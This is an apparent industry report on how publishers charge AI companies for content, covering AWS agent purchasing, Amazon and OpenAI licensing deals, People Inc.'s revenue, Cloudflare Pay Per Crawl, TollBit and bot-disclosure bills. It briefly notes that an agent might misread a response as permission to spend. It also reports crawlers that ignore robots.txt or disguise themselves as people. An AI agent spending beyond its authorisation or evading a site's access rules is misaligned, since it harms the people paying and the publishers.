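Since November 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one, have also been able to buy from the marketplace. A company gives its agent a budget and rules for choosing what to buy, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). Agents can buy data and content as well as software, according to Haranas's *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (2026). Sellers have to register with AWS, pass its usual review and add AWS's payment code to their product before an agent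 can buy from them.

An agent preparing a report on television advertising might need one ADWEEK article and never need the magazine again. Few people would set up an account to buy an article for 12 cents, but an agent could buy it during the task if the seller had added the payment code.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* (2026), about an earlier payment tool for agents, warns that an agent may misread a response as permission to spend, or pay twice when it retries a failed request. AWS therefore lets the developer set a spending limit and an expiry time for each session. Software outside the AI model checks every payment against the limit, so the model's reasoning can't override it.

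The same tool lets agents pay for articles on publishers' own websites. Since June 2026, publishers that deliver their pages through CloudFront, AWS's network of servers for websites, have been able to charge AI crawlers for each request, as Cloudflare's customers can. They can set different prices for search and training crawlers, according to AWS (2026). AWS takes no fee on the revenue, but publishers pay for the firewall that handles the charging.

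AWS now sells services to both sides: publishers can use its firewall to request payment, and developers can use its payment tool to pay. Either way, the publisher is paid when an article is delivered. Microsoft hopes to measure how much an article contributed to an answer, but none of the AWS services described so far does this. The publisher gives up the chance of a higher price for an important answer, but it can check each sale against its own records.

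### Amazon's own deals with publishers

Amazon also licenses content for its own use. In May 2025, the New York Times announced a multiyear agreement to license its work to Amazon, including recipes from NYT Cooking and sports coverage from The Athletic. Amazon can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa, and can train its own models on the text. The two companies have not disclosed the price, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year.

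That is at most half the yearly average of News Corp's reported deal with OpenAI, but at least four times OpenAI's highest reported offer to other news organisations for training rights. The comparison is rough because the deals cover different titles and uses. A yearly sum suggests a flat fee, though the contract could also include usage-based payments.

The Times signed a deal with Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft, so it objected to copying without payment, not to AI products as such. The deal gave Amazon well-known journalism for Alexa and some protection if courts rule against unlicensed training.

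Amazon also made direct deals in 2025 with Condé Nast and Hearst to use their content in Rufus, its shopping assistant. When it introduced a new version of Alexa that year, it said the assistant would draw on the Associated Press, Reuters, Time and more than 200 local newspapers, among others. It did not disclose what those publishers would be paid. Several of the publishers in these deals later joined Microsoft's pilot, so the two companies' marketplaces would probably start with many of the same sellers.

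With these deals, Amazon doesn't need a marketplace to supply Alexa or Rufus. The plan Perloff and Woo described was aimed at other companies' AI products, which fits the slides from AWS. If Amazon also bought through the marketplace, it would have the same conflict of interest as Microsoft.

Publishers might find it harder to stand up to Amazon than to Microsoft. Many magazine websites earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something from Amazon, and some also sell advertising through Amazon. A magazine in a dispute with Amazon over the price of its car-seat tests, for example, could already depend on Amazon for much of the income from those tests. There is no evidence that Amazon has used this against a publisher in talks about AI.

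Amazon doesn't always ask for a licence. It has reportedly bought printed books, scanned them for AI training and destroyed them (Gonzales, 2026, *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI*). The shop is paid for one copy, but the publisher isn't paid for the training.

### Could AWS ban unlicensed content?

AI companies could ignore a marketplace run by Amazon and copy articles for free, as they can with Microsoft's. Messer suggested to Digiday that AWS could address this because AI companies run their products on its servers. Its contracts already exclude services that infringe copyright, such as The Pirate Bay, a site for sharing pirated films and music. AWS could add a rule against AI companies, in Messer's words, "using stolen content on our servers". A company that broke it would risk losing all the computing it rents from AWS, a much bigger loss than being shut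 out of a marketplace.

AWS has used this power before, suspending the social network Parler in January 2021 over posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month. AWS could read those posts and quote them to Parler, but unlicensed articles are much harder to identify.

Suppose a start-up rents servers from AWS, copies 10,000 articles from a newspaper's website and uses them to answer questions. AWS can tell that the start-up's servers are connecting to the website, but it can't read the pages because the connection is normally encrypted. Even if it could, it wouldn't know whether the start-up had permission, because the newspaper might have sold the start-up a licence through Microsoft's marketplace or directly under a confidential contract.

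Once the articles are in storage, AWS would have to open its customers' files to find them. Banks and hospitals would object strongly to this, and many customers encrypt their files with keys that AWS can't use. Even a search of the files wouldn't show whether a copy of an article was licensed, because licensed and unlicensed copies contain the same words.

The start-up could also keep the copying away from AWS by training its model on another company's servers and uploading only the finished model, or by buying the text from a data broker. In the second case, AWS would see a payment to the broker and a delivery of text, but nothing showing where the broker got it.

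AWS says its firewall can classify more than 650 types of AI bots and agents. The firewall confirms the identity of some by a cryptographic signature or a published range of internet addresses, and guesses at others from their behaviour. A newspaper can use it to see which company is probably crawling its website, but the firewall has no record of that company's licences.

Acting on complaints would be more practical than monitoring every customer. The newspaper's logs contain the internet address that each crawler used. If the address belongs to AWS, AWS can look up which customer was renting it and ask for an explanation. In a similar case in June 2024, WIRED reported that AWS was investigating whether Perplexity had broken AWS's rules by scraping websites that had tried to keep it out. Perplexity said its crawler on AWS obeyed robots.txt. Amazon did not announce any penalty.

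AWS would also have to define "stolen". If it meant any article used without a licence, AWS would be forbidding copying that the courts may yet allow as fair use. If it meant only copying that a court had found unlawful, publishers would have to win their lawsuits first, and would then need AWS's help much less.

A strict definition would also affect AWS's most important customers. Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic relied on fair use for years and first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026. If AWS had introduced Messer's rule in February, it would have had to consider whether Anthropic's model Claude could stay on Bedrock. Removing Claude would have cut off every business that had built a product on it there. Amazon has instead extended its partnership with Anthropic. Its 2 December announcement, *AWS and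 Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), says that customers can now run Claude in their own data centres on AWS equipment.

OpenAI would be just as awkward a case. AWS also offers its models through Bedrock, and Tobitt lists USA Today Co., the Seattle Times and Newsday among the publishers that have recently sued OpenAI. AWS would have to decide whether one of its own suppliers had stolen from those publishers before a court ruled. If reports that AWS itself trains on printed books are correct, it would also need to exempt that practice or change it.

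A small start-up has more to fear from a ban, because it brings AWS little revenue and would find it expensive to move. Moving may get easier, though. In October 2026, Britain's competition regulator said that AWS and Microsoft had cut the fees for switching to another cloud provider but had to do more, as Stanciuc reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). If AWS were the only provider with such a ban, a start-up that wanted to keep scraping could switch to another. The regulator might also scrutinise a cloud company that threatened to cut off customers unless they bought licences, particularly if it sold the licences itself.

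Messer's rule would therefore mainly affect small companies, although large ones do most of the copying that publishers complain about. AWS could more easily enforce a narrower rule against getting around paywalls and technical blocks, because a publisher could often prove a breach from its own logs and AWS would not need to decide what counts as fair use. This rule would help newspapers with paywalls but not those that leave their articles open to everyone.

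## People Inc.: what one publisher sells and earns

People Inc. licensed its articles to OpenAI and acted on its own to stop unlicensed copying by blocking AI companies that didn't pay. It then helped Microsoft design its marketplace. Its parent company reports to investors every quarter, so outsiders can track some of the resulting revenue.

People Inc. owns more than 40 brands, among them People, Allrecipes, Investopedia and Better Homes & Gardens. It was called Dotdash Meredith until 2025. Its parent, then called IAC, is now People Incorporated. Much of what it publishes is recipes, health advice, personal finance and product tests, subjects that people also ask chatbots about.

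### What OpenAI pays

After IAC's coalition of publishers collapsed, Dotdash Meredith signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in May 2024. The agreement lets OpenAI train its models on the publisher's articles and show excerpts and summaries in ChatGPT's answers, according to Media Operator's *OpenAI’s deal streak with publishers continues*.

The companies did not announce a price, but IAC's finance chief, Christopher Halpin, gave investors enough information to estimate one. Digital licensing revenue grew by $4.9 million in the second quarter of 2024, and Halpin said about half of that came from OpenAI. The deal had run for only about 60% of the quarter. *Dotdash Meredith Sees Double Digit Revenue Growth in Q2 2024* (Donnelly, 2024) calculates that $2.45 million for 60% of a quarter is about $4.1 million for a full quarter, or $16.3 million a year. The estimate depends on what Halpin meant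 by "about half". The fee would be $14.7 million a year if OpenAI's share of the growth was 45%, and $18 million if it was 55%.

The central estimate is about a third of the yearly average of News Corp's reported deal, but more than three times the most that OpenAI reportedly offered other news organisations for training rights. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the fee was only about 1% of the publisher's total revenue, which was on course to exceed $1.5 billion in 2024. It made up a larger share of profit because OpenAI was paying for articles that already existed. If 90% of the fee was profit, as Donnelly assumed, the deal supplied about 12% of the publisher's operating income that quarter.

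The $16.3 million is only the fixed part of the fee. OpenAI also makes a variable payment that depends on how ChatGPT uses the content in its output, according to heise online's *OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith more than 16 million for data*. The size of that payment is unknown. The split makes sense for a licence covering both training and answers, since OpenAI can count uses only in answers.

### Blocking crawlers to find buyers

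More than a year later, OpenAI was still almost the only AI company paying. "But nobody else really is," People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, said in Flashes & Flames' *Neil Vogel on why Google must change on AI* (2025). In early July 2025, People Inc. had begun blocking AI crawlers through Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors and can block page requests. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, told Digiday within about a day that the block had stopped millions of requests from companies without a licence.

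Vogel said that phones then "started to ring". Business Today (2025) reported that by mid-September several large AI companies had opened talks but none had finalised a contract. On a call on 4 November, he told investors that blocking had brought "almost everyone to the table" and announced the agreement with Microsoft. A month later, People Inc. (2025) announced a multi-year deal to supply current articles to users of Meta AI, Meta's assistant.

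The order of events fits Vogel's account but doesn't prove that blocking produced the deals. Microsoft was already paying, or planning to pay, other publishers for Copilot Daily before July 2025, and it was discussing a marketplace with publishers by September. It might have approached a company as large as People Inc. even without the blocking. Vogel was also explaining his strategy to shareholders, who would want to hear that it worked.

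There is still good reason to think blocking helped. A licence gives an AI company mainly legal protection if it can copy a recipe for free, but once the publisher blocks its crawler, the licence also gives it access to the recipe. Blocking also protects companies that have already paid, because their competitors can no longer take the same articles from the publisher's site. It can't recover copies that crawlers made before July 2025, so it protects future product tests better than old recipes.

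### "À la carte" and "all-you-can-eat"

On the November call, transcribed in Fintool's *IAC* (2025), Vogel said the market offered publishers two kinds of deal. He called Microsoft's marketplace "à la carte", because buyers pay for content as they need it, and the OpenAI agreement "all-you-can-eat", because OpenAI can use as much as it likes. He said People Inc. was happy with either kind as long as AI companies respected its content and paid for it.

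People Inc. has income from both a fixed fee and a marketplace. OpenAI pays it about $4 million a quarter even if the marketplace stays small, and it can earn more from the marketplace if demand grows.

The two deals differ less sharply than Vogel's restaurant comparison suggests, because OpenAI's variable payment already rises with some kinds of use. It is impossible to say which deal would pay more for an extra thousand answers without knowing the rates.

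Vogel also described People Inc. as "physically in the room" with Microsoft while it worked out the marketplace. Jon Roberts told Digiday much the same (*People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, 2025). People Inc. could therefore argue for terms that suit a large publisher before Microsoft offers a standard contract to everyone else.

### Fewer visits

In mid-2024, Google showed AI Overviews on roughly 15% of searches in the publisher's subjects, and IAC told shareholders that the effect on traffic was negligible. By the third quarter of 2026 the share was 82%, according to the company's presentation, cited in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). Donnelly reported in mid-2024 that core sessions, which are visits to the company's most important websites (now 19 of them), were up 9%. They fell 6% in the third quarter of 2025 and another 26% a year later.

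| People Inc. | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sessions | 2.17bn | 1.61bn | −26% |
| Digital advertising | about $161m | about $148m | −8% |
| Licensing | about $35.4m | $52.7m | +49% |
| All digital revenue | $283.2m | $288.5m | +2% |
| Print revenue | $152.6m | $127.6m | −16% |

The results come from Rijo, except for the 2025 advertising figure, which comes from Digiday's article at the time. The 2026 advertising figure and the 2025 licensing figure are calculated from the percentage changes.

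The company attributes the lost sessions mainly to "AI-oriented search and content discovery experiences". Some of the loss clearly came from Google, whose share of traffic to the core brands fell from roughly two-thirds at its peak to 54% in 2023, 24% in the third quarter of 2025 and about 21% in the second quarter of 2026. A Japanese trade report, *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), puts the fall in visits from Google search at 70% over two years.

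But Google search can't account for all of the latest drop. It supplied about 520 million sessions in the third quarter of 2025, or 24% of 2.17 billion. A year later, total sessions had fallen by 560 million, more than Google had supplied, and Google was still sending a substantial number. If its share stayed near 21%, its visits fell by only about 180 million, roughly a third of the loss. Unless People Inc. measures traffic shares and sessions differently, most of the missing visits used to come from elsewhere. Some of those visitors may now ask a chatbot instead of going directly to Allrecipes, which would fit the company's explanation. Others may have stopped visiting for reasons unrelated to AI.

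Google is also sending fewer visitors to Ziff Davis, another large American digital publisher, which lost 37% of its Google referrals (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). AI Overviews showed its content 2.7 billion times, ten times as often as people clicked. The 37% isn't directly comparable with People Inc.'s percentage, which covers visits from every source.

### What licensing replaced

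Licensing revenue rose by about $17.3 million, from $35.4 million to $52.7 million, while advertising revenue fell by about $13 million. The extra licensing revenue more than replaced the lost advertising and accounts for the $5.3 million growth in total digital revenue.

The advertising estimate is rough. It uses Digiday's figure of $161 million from November 2025, when the company reported digital revenue of $269 million for that quarter. In its latest results, the company puts digital revenue for the same quarter at $283.2 million. If the advertising figure were revised up in proportion, the fall in advertising revenue would be closer to $13.6 million, which would not change the comparison.

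Digital adjusted EBITDA, the company's preferred measure of operating profit, fell from $73.2 million to $72 million even though licensing revenue grew. Print revenue fell by $25 million, more than licensing gained, so total revenue fell by 5%.

The $17.3 million can't all be attributed to AI companies, because licensing revenue also includes money from Apple News and other partners that republish articles. Licensing revenue grew by 24% in the third quarter of 2025, before the Microsoft and Meta deals, and Digiday partly attributed that growth to Apple News+ and partners such as YouTube. OpenAI's fixed fee didn't contribute to the latest rise, because OpenAI was already paying it a year earlier.

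If the older partners' payments had again raised licensing revenue by 24%, they would have added $8.5 million, leaving $8.8 million for new AI deals and larger variable payments from OpenAI. At 9%, the growth rate just before the OpenAI deal, the remainder would be $14.1 million. Both rates are guesses, and payments from Apple could have grown faster than either. People Inc. attributes growth in revenue that doesn't depend on website visits, now 43% of digital revenue, to events and licences with AI companies. That suggests AI deals contributed noticeably, but it doesn't show how much each deal contributed.

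Microsoft's share of any new AI revenue is even less certain. Meta and perhaps other companies supplied some of that revenue, and Microsoft's marketplace was still a pilot with one publicly named outside buyer. The licensing total is consistent with the marketplace paying People Inc. anywhere from almost nothing to several million dollars a quarter.

### Why it doesn't block Google

People Inc. blocks AI companies that don't pay, except Google. Google uses the same crawler for search results and AI answers, so a publisher that blocks it also disappears from search (Roberts, 2025, *Google’s AI is the ‘worst’ for stealing content, says People CEO*). Vogel, People Inc.'s CEO, called Google a "bad actor" for this.

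In July 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". A few weeks later he told investors that the company was "clearly not turning this off now", because Google still sent too many visitors (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). He would like to keep the articles in Google's search results but out of its AI products. Britain's competition regulator has told Google to separate the two, and Google is testing a way to do it, but American publishers can't use it yet.

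A rough estimate supports Vogel's decision. If digital advertising fell in proportion to visits, losing the 21% that come from Google would cost about $31 million a quarter, more than seven times OpenAI's estimated fixed fee. The estimate includes some advertising revenue from outside the company's own websites, which inflates it, but leaves out the commissions that People Inc. earns when readers buy products it recommends, which lowers it.

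The balance could still change, because People Inc. has less to lose from blocking Google each quarter that Google sends it fewer visitors. Google has more to lose from a block if its AI answers rely heavily on the publisher's work. But Google also knows that carrying out the threat would be expensive for People Inc. Vogel's public remarks may be partly an attempt to bargain, and he said the aim was a fair economic deal.

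People Inc. is already suing Google, over advertising technology rather than AI. It seeks hundreds of millions of dollars in damages for losses it attributes to Google's monopoly. Halpin expected the case to cost about $4 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, roughly what OpenAI pays People Inc. in fixed fees each quarter.

### Articles for machines

The company is also changing how it delivers articles to AI companies that do pay. At first it let some partners crawl its websites. It then stored articles on AWS for partners to collect, which made it easier to send corrections and withdraw material. Now it is building custom APIs, which let a partner's software request an article directly (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*).

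A web page contains menus, layout instructions and code for advertisements as well as the article. Jon Roberts said that 90% of such a page is "junk" to an AI agent. The new interfaces can send the article in Markdown, a simple text format, with its author and publication date. The model then processes less text, which costs the AI company less, and it can use the date to distinguish this month's mortgage advice from advice published in 2019.

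This gives buyers a reason to pay regardless of how courts rule on fair use. A company that scrapes the page gets the same words but has to clean them up and check for corrections itself. Avoiding that work is probably worth less than the articles themselves, and Abu-Fadel reports no prices, launch date or named customers for the interfaces.

### Hiring and firing

People Inc. cut 195 jobs, about 6% of its staff, on 29 October 2026, four days before its parent published the results. *People Inc. Cuts 195 Staffers Across Print and Legacy Web Brands* (Knapp, 2026) reports that, according to Vogel's memo, most of the jobs were in print and older web businesses, and the company had hired 320 people during the year. The company had cut a similar proportion of its staff a year earlier to pay for new projects.

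These cuts show that a publisher can earn much more from licensing and still employ fewer people in the shrinking parts of its business. They don't mean that licensing has failed, and AI is not their only likely cause. Print revenue was already falling by 7% a year in the spring of 2024, when AI Overviews had barely started.

### Could a small publisher do the same?

A small publisher could copy some of this strategy but would be unlikely to get the same results. If OpenAI paid a local newspaper the same fixed fee relative to revenue as it pays People Inc., a newspaper with annual sales of $500,000 would get about $5,000. That is too little to justify negotiating, so the newspaper would need a standard contract like the one Microsoft is preparing.

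A local newspaper could block the same crawlers as People Inc., but an AI company would hardly notice the loss unless the newspaper had information that nobody else had. People Inc. withheld dozens of well-known brands at once. It also had a chief innovation officer to design new interfaces, and several other sources of income to support it while it waited for buyers.

The decline in visits is more likely to extend to small publishers. A recipe website that still gets two-thirds of its readers from Google, as People Inc. once did, is less able to block Google and has more to lose from AI Overviews. It may also have no licensing revenue to offset the loss.

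A publisher that lives on subscriptions can more easily refuse AI deals because its readers pay it directly. Ankler Media, which sells paid newsletters, has blocked all AI crawlers and isn't looking for deals. Its chief executive, Janice Min, said at the conference covered by Fortune's Roberts that technology platforms offer publishers money and withdraw it once they have what they need.

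## Cloudflare and TollBit: charging crawlers at the website

People Inc. used Cloudflare's network to block crawlers whose owners hadn't paid. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has also been testing Pay Per Crawl, which quotes these crawlers a price, and the New York start-up TollBit sells a similar service. The crawler requests a page at its usual address, and the website, or the network that delivers its pages, identifies the crawler and then admits it, refuses it or asks for payment. This method doesn't require a central catalogue of articles.

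### One request, step by step

Suppose an AI company's crawler requests an article from a newspaper that charges 1 cent per crawl. The request first reaches Cloudflare, which identifies the crawler and looks up the newspaper's setting for it. According to PPC Land, a publisher can give each crawler free access, charge it a set price or block it.

If the newspaper charges this crawler, Cloudflare withholds the article and sends back a "402 Payment Required" response that includes the price. Every response on the web carries a three-digit code, such as 404 when a page doesn't exist. Code 402 was meant for digital payments, but hardly anyone had used it. If the crawler's owner accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay. Cloudflare then delivers the article and confirms the charge, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025).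 A crawler can also offer to pay in its first request, which saves a step.

Cloudflare is the merchant of record, meaning it makes the sale and bills the AI company. The newspaper receives its money through Stripe, a payment processor, and can see how many deliveries succeeded. A thousand paid crawls would cost the AI company $10. The newspaper needs an account with Cloudflare but no contract with the AI company, so even a sale of a few dollars can be worth making.

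### How a crawler proves its identity

Cloudflare can't bill for a request without knowing who made it. A crawler normally gives its name in a short piece of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send the same text. DataDome (2026), a company that sells protection against automated traffic, sent requests to about 700,000 websites under a name that resembled ChatGPT's. Almost 80% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged the requests.

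An honest crawler can offer better proof of its identity. Its operator can publish the internet addresses it uses, so that a website can check whether a request came from one of them. The website can also do a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name that belongs to an address. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures. The operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The crawler signs its requests with the private key, which an impostor using the crawler's name wouldn't have, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

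DataDome found that 80% of AI agents identified themselves by name alone. Many of those names may have been accurate, but a website that charges by name could bill the wrong company. A signature solves that problem, though it doesn't show what the company will do with the article and doesn't help with a crawler disguised as a person using a browser. The website has to judge such a visitor by its behaviour, and rules that are too strict will turn away readers.

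### From Pay Per Crawl to Pay Per Use

Pay Per Crawl was still in private testing in December 2025, when Cloudflare added more flexible pricing and let verified crawlers download a list of participating websites (Cloudflare changelog, *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)*, 2025). Before that, a crawler had to request pages from a site to find out whether it charged. The list gives buyers a basic catalogue of websites, but not of articles.

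Digiday reported in February 2026 that Cloudflare had also bought Human Native, the start-up that James Smith co-founded. Human Native prepares publishers' content for AI developers, which is a different business from charging crawlers for access to a website. For example, a developer that wants 20 years of car-seat tests in a consistent format would rather receive one clean file than crawl thousands of pages.

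In July 2026, Cloudflare said it was starting to turn Pay Per Crawl into "Pay Per Use". In the announcement, *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling a crude measure of value, because one crawled page may contribute to thousands of answers and another to none. More than half of the requests from crawlers that Cloudflare considers legitimate are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

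Cloudflare is testing two alternatives in what it describes as an experiment. Ceramic.ai, which runs a search service for AI, pays publishers when their content appears in its results. You.com, another AI search company, lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed.

Under Ceramic's model, a publisher could earn far more from an article that many people ask about. But the publisher could no longer count sales itself, because only Ceramic sees how often an article appears in its results. Ceramic will report the queries, pages and their ranking to publishers, which is more detail than Microsoft has publicly promised. Publishers would still depend on figures from Ceramic, the buyer.

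The change also means that publishers no longer set the price, though they can decline to take part. In the original scheme, a publisher entered a price per crawl in Cloudflare's dashboard. In the new trials, as PPC Land points out, AI companies bring their own payment models and Cloudflare supplies the infrastructure.

Neither trial appears to pay for training, although Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Websites can charge training crawlers per crawl, just as they can other crawlers. If Cloudflare replaced per-crawl pricing entirely with payment for search results, publishers would lose one of the few ways to charge for training without negotiating a licence.

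Cloudflare also began blocking training crawlers by default on new customers' websites in 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), its policy for new customers from 15 September 2026 was to block training crawlers and live agents on pages with advertisements, but admit search crawlers. It would also block crawlers that combine search with training, including Google's and Microsoft's, wherever a customer had chosen to block training. Existing customers could opt out beforehand. A publisher that overlooked the change could therefore lose its place in Google's results, a loss that People Inc. has decided it can't accept.

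### Few figures on sales

By early December 2026, Cloudflare did not appear to have published how many websites charge crawlers, how much they charge, how many crawls AI companies have paid for or how much publishers have received. It also gave no prices for the Ceramic and You.com trials. Its network serves more than 20% of the web, but that figure includes sites that could charge crawlers and don't.

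Cloudflare's first-year review says that blocking crawlers created scarcity and led to better deals for publishers. It counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but some of these were unrelated to Cloudflare. It gives no figures showing that blocking raised the price of any of them. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that most licences are still negotiated individually and are unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost.

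Cloudflare serves buyers as well as sellers of content, since nearly 80% of leading AI companies use its services. That could help it persuade AI companies to pay, but Cloudflare also risks offending its own customers whenever it blocks a crawler.

### TollBit's paywall for bots

TollBit offers publishers a paywall that applies only to bots. A publisher's website redirects AI crawlers to the paywall, and AI companies can pay for licensed access to articles through TollBit. The company also runs a marketplace and gives publishers statistics on the bots that visit their sites.

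TollBit's latest analysis covers 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. It is unclear how many of them charge crawlers. TollBit does not appear to have published its average price, the number of paid crawls or its total payouts. Its *State of the AI Bots* reports that hits on its paywall rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but a hit means that a bot reached the paywall, whether or not it paid.

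The same analysis shows why publishers want to charge. In the first half of 2026, European websites received one human visitor from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots. If a human visit earns a newspaper 2 cents in advertising, the newspaper gets 2 cents for every 179 crawls. Charging 1 cent per crawl would bring in $1.79, and charging a tenth of a cent would bring in about 18 cents, if the bots paid rather than went elsewhere.

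### How often crawlers ignore robots.txt

The best-known figures on whether crawlers obey publishers' instructions also come from TollBit. It found that about 13% of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. The share was 30% by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages those sites had told them to avoid.

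The latest figure covers only Europe and only page fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, whereas the 30% covers AI bots of all types, so the difference between them doesn't show that compliance has improved. TollBit also counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the crawler operator's stated policy. Perplexity shares OpenAI's position on visits that users initiate, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt. Some of the recorded violations therefore reflect a disagreement about what the rules cover rather than a broken promise, though publishers that want payment don't get it in either case.

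Three fetchers, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider (run by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance) and Youbot, account for much of the problem. Each visited forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. Youbot belongs to You.com, one of the two companies helping Cloudflare test fairer ways of paying publishers. Other bots may seem more compliant than they are because few sites disallow them. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, for example, compared with 26% in North America.

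TollBit also found that bots ignored robots.txt instructions nearly three times as often at the median European site as at the median North American one. Only 456 of its publishers are European, and Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news industry association INMA, told Digiday that the mix of publishers might explain some of the results. TollBit also reported a regional gap in the amount of bot traffic, which Cloudflare and DataDome did not find, but that comparison did not cover compliance with robots.txt.

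DataDome's larger September 2026 report combines a year of traffic from more than 75,000 customer sites with a test of 21,491 popular websites, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). In the year to June 2026, traffic from "bad bots" grew by 124% and scraping by 185%, while human traffic grew by 13%. These figures count attempts, including those that DataDome blocked, and don't measure how many of the bots ignored robots.txt.

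In the test, DataDome sent ten kinds of bot to each website's homepage. About 65% of the sites let all ten in, and 2.4% blocked all ten. Most publishers want everyone to see their homepage, so the result doesn't show how many sites would have let the bots read an article behind a paywall. It suggests that most websites aren't ready to charge, since a site that admits every bot has no way to collect from one that refuses to pay.

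A bigger difficulty for pay-per-crawl is that some AI crawlers may not identify themselves. Identified AI agents made up only 1.25% of requests to DataDome's customers, whereas scraping by bad bots made up about 11%. Some of those scrapers collect prices or contact details for purposes unrelated to AI. But DataDome suggests that AI data collection also happens outside the traffic labelled as AI, according to a Japanese trade report, *悪性ボットトラフィック124%増、DataDome調査でAIエージェントのログインページ到達は8倍超に* (久遠, 2026). If so, a system that bills crawlers that identify themselves will charge the most honest companies and miss many of the others.

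TollBit and DataDome both sell protection against crawlers, so they benefit from alarming figures. Neither company's figures come from a random sample of the web, and websites that hire such companies may attract more bots than average. Still, the bots' requests are real, and the finding that many crawlers ignore robots.txt is consistent with OpenAI's and Perplexity's own policies. One publishing executive told Digiday that the file was useless.

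### Blocking costs readers too

Some publishers now block AI bots instead of relying on requests to stay away. Reuters and Time block them by default and admit only those they have approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). The Atlantic admits bots only from companies that have a commercial or strategic deal with it.

A price blocks any crawler that won't pay it, and blocking can lose a publisher money. A study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, cited by PPC Land, found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If advertising revenue fell in proportion, a website with $1 million a year in advertising revenue would lose $70,000. At 1 cent per crawl, it would need seven million paid crawls a year to make up the difference. A publisher that relies on subscriptions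 has less to lose, and one whose articles AI companies badly need may be able to charge much more than a cent.

### Buying a copy from someone else

An AI developer may never visit the publisher's website, because it can buy the text from data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily. Pachal writes that the brokers' customers include advertising agencies, investment firms and even other publishers.

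The media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein found 21 such vendors and more than 70 companies that pay them for publishers' content, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The buyers he names include IBM, Apple, Salesforce and the law firm Latham & Watkins. AWS is also a buyer, although it sells publishers a tool for charging crawlers. You.com is one of the vendors. TollBit (2026) keeps its own index of these companies and notes that many don't follow robots.txt by default.

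Goldstein took the $1 billion estimate for this market from the research firm Mordor Intelligence. Companies also buy scraped prices, job advertisements and property listings, and it is unclear how much of the total comes from journalism.

He argues that publishers don't need to create demand for a marketplace, because the companies on his list have already shown that they will pay. But they have shown this only at a broker's prices, which don't have to cover the cost of reporting. A million pages cost $1,000 at Exa's rate and $10,000 from websites that charge 1 cent per crawl. The broker is also more convenient, because it finds the relevant pages and sends a single bill.

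Charging brokers for each crawl wouldn't solve this by itself. If a broker pays a newspaper 1 cent for an article and sells the text to 1,000 customers for a tenth of a cent each, the broker takes in $1 and the newspaper gets only the original cent. The newspaper would need a licence that forbids resale or gives it a share of the revenue, and a way to find out if a broker broke the terms.

Sellers of licensed content say it is better than scraped content. Smith told Digiday that scraping is bad for AI developers' products. Publishers such as People Inc. can supply cleaner text and send corrections, but brokers can also clean up text, and an old recipe may not need corrections.

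Access to paywalled articles is a stronger selling point, since brokers can't easily get past a sound paywall. But some paywalls let scrapers through, and the publishers behind them have to compete with cheap copies of their own work. TollBit offers publishers a test in which they enter an article's address and see which scrapers can extract it.

Licensed content also carries less legal risk, and a bank or a hospital might pay extra for that while fair use is unsettled. But Goldstein's list shows that some large companies and even a law firm already buy from brokers, so the legal risk hasn't deterred them yet.

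Marketplaces will therefore struggle to sell an ordinary open web page for more than a broker charges, unless publishers can block the brokers or a court ruling makes the cheaper copy legally risky to use.

### Attempts to enforce payment

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), which represents online advertising companies and publishers, has drafted a bill called the AI Accountability for Publishers Act. Digiday reported in February 2026 that the bill would hold AI companies accountable for illicit scraping and for disobeying a "no crawling" instruction in robots.txt. That instruction is now only a request, and the bill would give it legal force. A publisher could then refuse access until an AI company paid, even without software that can stop every bot.

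The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill before Congress, would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose, such as search, training or retrieval, before they access a website. It would also ban using undisclosed bots in ways likely to damage or burden a site, and disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*), enough to pay for 5.3 million crawls at 1 cent each.

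Two Republicans and a Democrat introduced the bill in July 2026. It was with a House committee at the end of September, when executives from more than 300 publishers went to Washington to lobby for it. New York passed its own Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June.

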